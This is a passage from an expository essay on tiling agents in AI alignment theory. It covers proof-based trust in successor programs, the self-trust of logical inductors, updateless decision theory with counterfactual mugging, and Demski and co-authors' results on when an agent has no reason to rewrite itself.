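The trust it provides is also limited. When the program accepts a successor, it has a proof that this successor will accept chocolate. It can show only that there will be proofs of goodness for the successor's own successors. We can conclude that every successor in the chain will accept chocolate, but only by assuming that *T* proves nothing false. The program still can't make that assumption about its own proofs, so most of the trust depends on our making it.

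A reader of Payor's post suggested settling for a high probability of safety. If each generation has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that all of the first 100 are safe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves with each generation, the total risk stays below 2% however long the chain gets. Payor agreed that a realistic system might need something like this, but asked what reason we would have to trust the probabilities.

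### Probabilities that learn to trust themselves

The most developed answer is *logical induction*, a method Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before working them out. A program that has not yet calculated the billionth digit of π might assign a 50% probability to the digit being even. Anyone with a faster computer could calculate the digit and win money by betting against the program, but this would not show that the program was irrational. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required only that no *efficient* trading rule can make unlimited profits from the program's probabilities while risking a limited amount. They called a program that meets this standard a logical inductor.

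As Payor describes the self-trust result for logical inductors, an inductor comes to expect its later probabilities to agree with its present ones. If it learns that its later probability for a claim will be *p*, its present probability should approach *p* too. This is roughly van Fraassen's principle, applied to an agent that is still working out the consequences of what it knows.

The reason is similar to the argument about bets. Suppose the inductor's probabilities rose by an average of 0.1 each week for some easily recognised family of claims. A simple trading rule could buy tickets on those claims and sell them a week later, making about 10 cents on each $1 ticket. No efficient rule can keep doing this forever, so the pattern has to disappear. Some of the inductor's self-trust is therefore justified, because it corrects any errors that such a rule could exploit.

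However, the guarantee holds only in the long run. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and it may make any finite number of mistakes. The guarantee also applies only to a later self that is the same program with more time to think. It doesn't cover a later self whose code someone has changed, which is the case that matters for self-modification.

### Trusting later choices

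Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport use this to prove theorems about agents that maximise expected utility. Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. They choose without first taking their observations into account, as does the agent that Soares and Fallenstein favour.

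*Counterfactual mugging*, a problem by Vladimir Nesov, shows how updateless decision theory differs from other theories. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $10. After tails, it pays the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Agents that would pay gain 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, causal and evidential decision theorists refuse because paying would only lose them $10, even though before the toss they would have wanted to rewrite themselves to pay. An updateless agent pays without needing to rewrite itself.

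In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start. Demski and co-authors prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its rewards depend only on what its policy effectively does. (Mr Z, who pays Adam for choosing irrationally, breaks this condition.) But Demski and co-authors find the result unsatisfying, because the agent settles everything in a single calculation, leaving no separate later choices to trust.

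The other version chooses one act at a time, without knowing what it will choose on other occasions. This is more realistic, but the choices may combine badly. Suppose an agent has to press a red or green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased in between. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability *q* to having pressed green the first time, pressing green now is worth 10*q* and pressing red is worth 5(1 − *q*), so it presses red if *q* is less than 1/3. It can therefore get stuck pressing red both times for $5, and would rather rewrite itself, like the paranoid agent whose selves rightly distrusted each other.

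One of their theorems assumes that the agent never falls into such a trap, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". Their main theorem requires the agent to reason about its own method of choice. Suppose a program runs a greenhouse. On Monday, it could rewrite itself so that it will open the vents on Friday, or it could leave that choice until Friday. The table shows what each assumption means in this case.

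| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | The rewrite fixes one response on another occasion and can't cause further rewrites |
| Fine-grained fairness | The rewrite is worth the same as only pretending to rewrite on Monday and opening the vents on Friday anyway |
| Faith in joint argmax | Without knowing which Friday act belongs to the best pair of Monday and Friday acts, the program expects at least as much from taking it as the best pair is worth |
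| Action coordination | The program is certain that the Friday act that looks best by itself is the one that belongs to the best pair |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The program is certain that it will take the act that looks best, though it need not know which act that is |

*Argmax* means the option with the highest value. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and the best pair of acts is worth 0.60. By fairness, any rewrite amounts to choosing some pair, so it is worth at most 0.60. By faith in joint argmax, the program expects at least 0.60 if it takes the Friday act from the best pair, whatever that act is. By coordination, this act will look best by itself, and by knowledge of its procedure, the program will take it. So leaving the choice until Friday is also worth at least 0.60, and the program has no reason to rewrite itself.

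The program can therefore trust a choice it can't predict. But Demski and co-authors admit that faith in joint argmax is a strong assumption. They compare it to a chess player knowing how good their next move will be before knowing what it is. Most of the trust in the conclusion comes from this assumption, because the assumption already requires the program to expect its later calculation to succeed.

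### When the faith is slightly wrong

Suppose the greenhouse program assigns some probability to an error in its Friday calculation. The best pair it can name is worth 0.60, but the expected value is only 0.55 if it leaves the Friday act to the calculation. A follow-up note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces the original assumption with one that allows such a gap. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so the 0.05 gap carries over to the conclusion. Rewriting can then look better than leaving Friday alone, but by no more than 0.05.

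Doubts about the assumptions on coordination and the decision procedure also add to the total. For each assumption, the proof compares the program's expectations under two descriptions of what it will do. If the program thinks there is a 1% chance that the assumption fails under each description, that doubt adds at most 0.02. The total is then 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.09. If the act of rewriting itself loses more than 0.09, the program will still not rewrite itself.

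*Tiling Without Omniscience* also gives conditions under which the agent's average error approaches zero as it learns. The agent has to face the same kind of choice repeatedly, find out what each pair of acts earns, and have choices that fit together in certain ways. A low average error then doesn't have to be assumed, because the agent can reach it through experience, but it doesn't rule out serious mistakes. If an agent had an error of 0.5 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and no error in between, its average error over 1,024 rounds would be about 0.005. It would still make a large error in round 1,024, and a single irreversible rewrite could ruin it.

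The agent doesn't need the conditions on how its choices fit together if it commits to keep trying every pair of acts, at a decreasing rate. Fine-grained fairness lets it test a rewrite's effects by carrying out the same acts without rewriting itself, so it needn't risk an irreversible change. But this requires rewards that stay the same over time and acts it can safely try. It doesn't help an agent that chooses only once, or one in an environment like Arora's, where a bad first action spoils everything that follows.

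### Whose beliefs the later self uses

Updateless agents can also trust their later selves more easily, because those selves judge acts by the agents' original credences. If those credences are poor, the added trust may not be worth relying on them. Demski and co-authors point out that this would be a serious problem for an agent based on logical induction, whose first beliefs may be nearly arbitrary.

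A variant of counterfactual mugging illustrates what a better agent should do. The coin may have any bias, all equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. Suppose the predictor asks what the agent would do *after those particular tosses*. If the agent has seen 20 heads in a row, the chance of heads on the next toss is 21/22. Paying is worth 100/22 − 210/22 = −$5, so the agent should refuse. In general, it should pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, the practice tosses make no difference, and the agent should pay as if the coin were fair. An updateless agent can therefore use what it has learned, except where it would have gained by committing itself in advance.

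Nobody had yet shown how an agent with limited computing power could judge when to trust its later self. Demski (2024) mentions a limited tiling result for agents that use logical induction in *Seeking Collaborators*, but the 2025 paper offers only conjectures about how to combine logical induction with updateless choice.

According to *Abram Demski*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, Demski has more recently turned to agents that do update on what they learn. In this work, one logical inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy, another represents the progress of AI, and Demski asks when the first should trust the second. People could compare the AI's earlier conclusions with what they later established for themselves, much as Eve checks Cassandra's record. The AI could then earn their trust in conclusions of the same kind, but they would need a further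 reason to trust conclusions they can't check.
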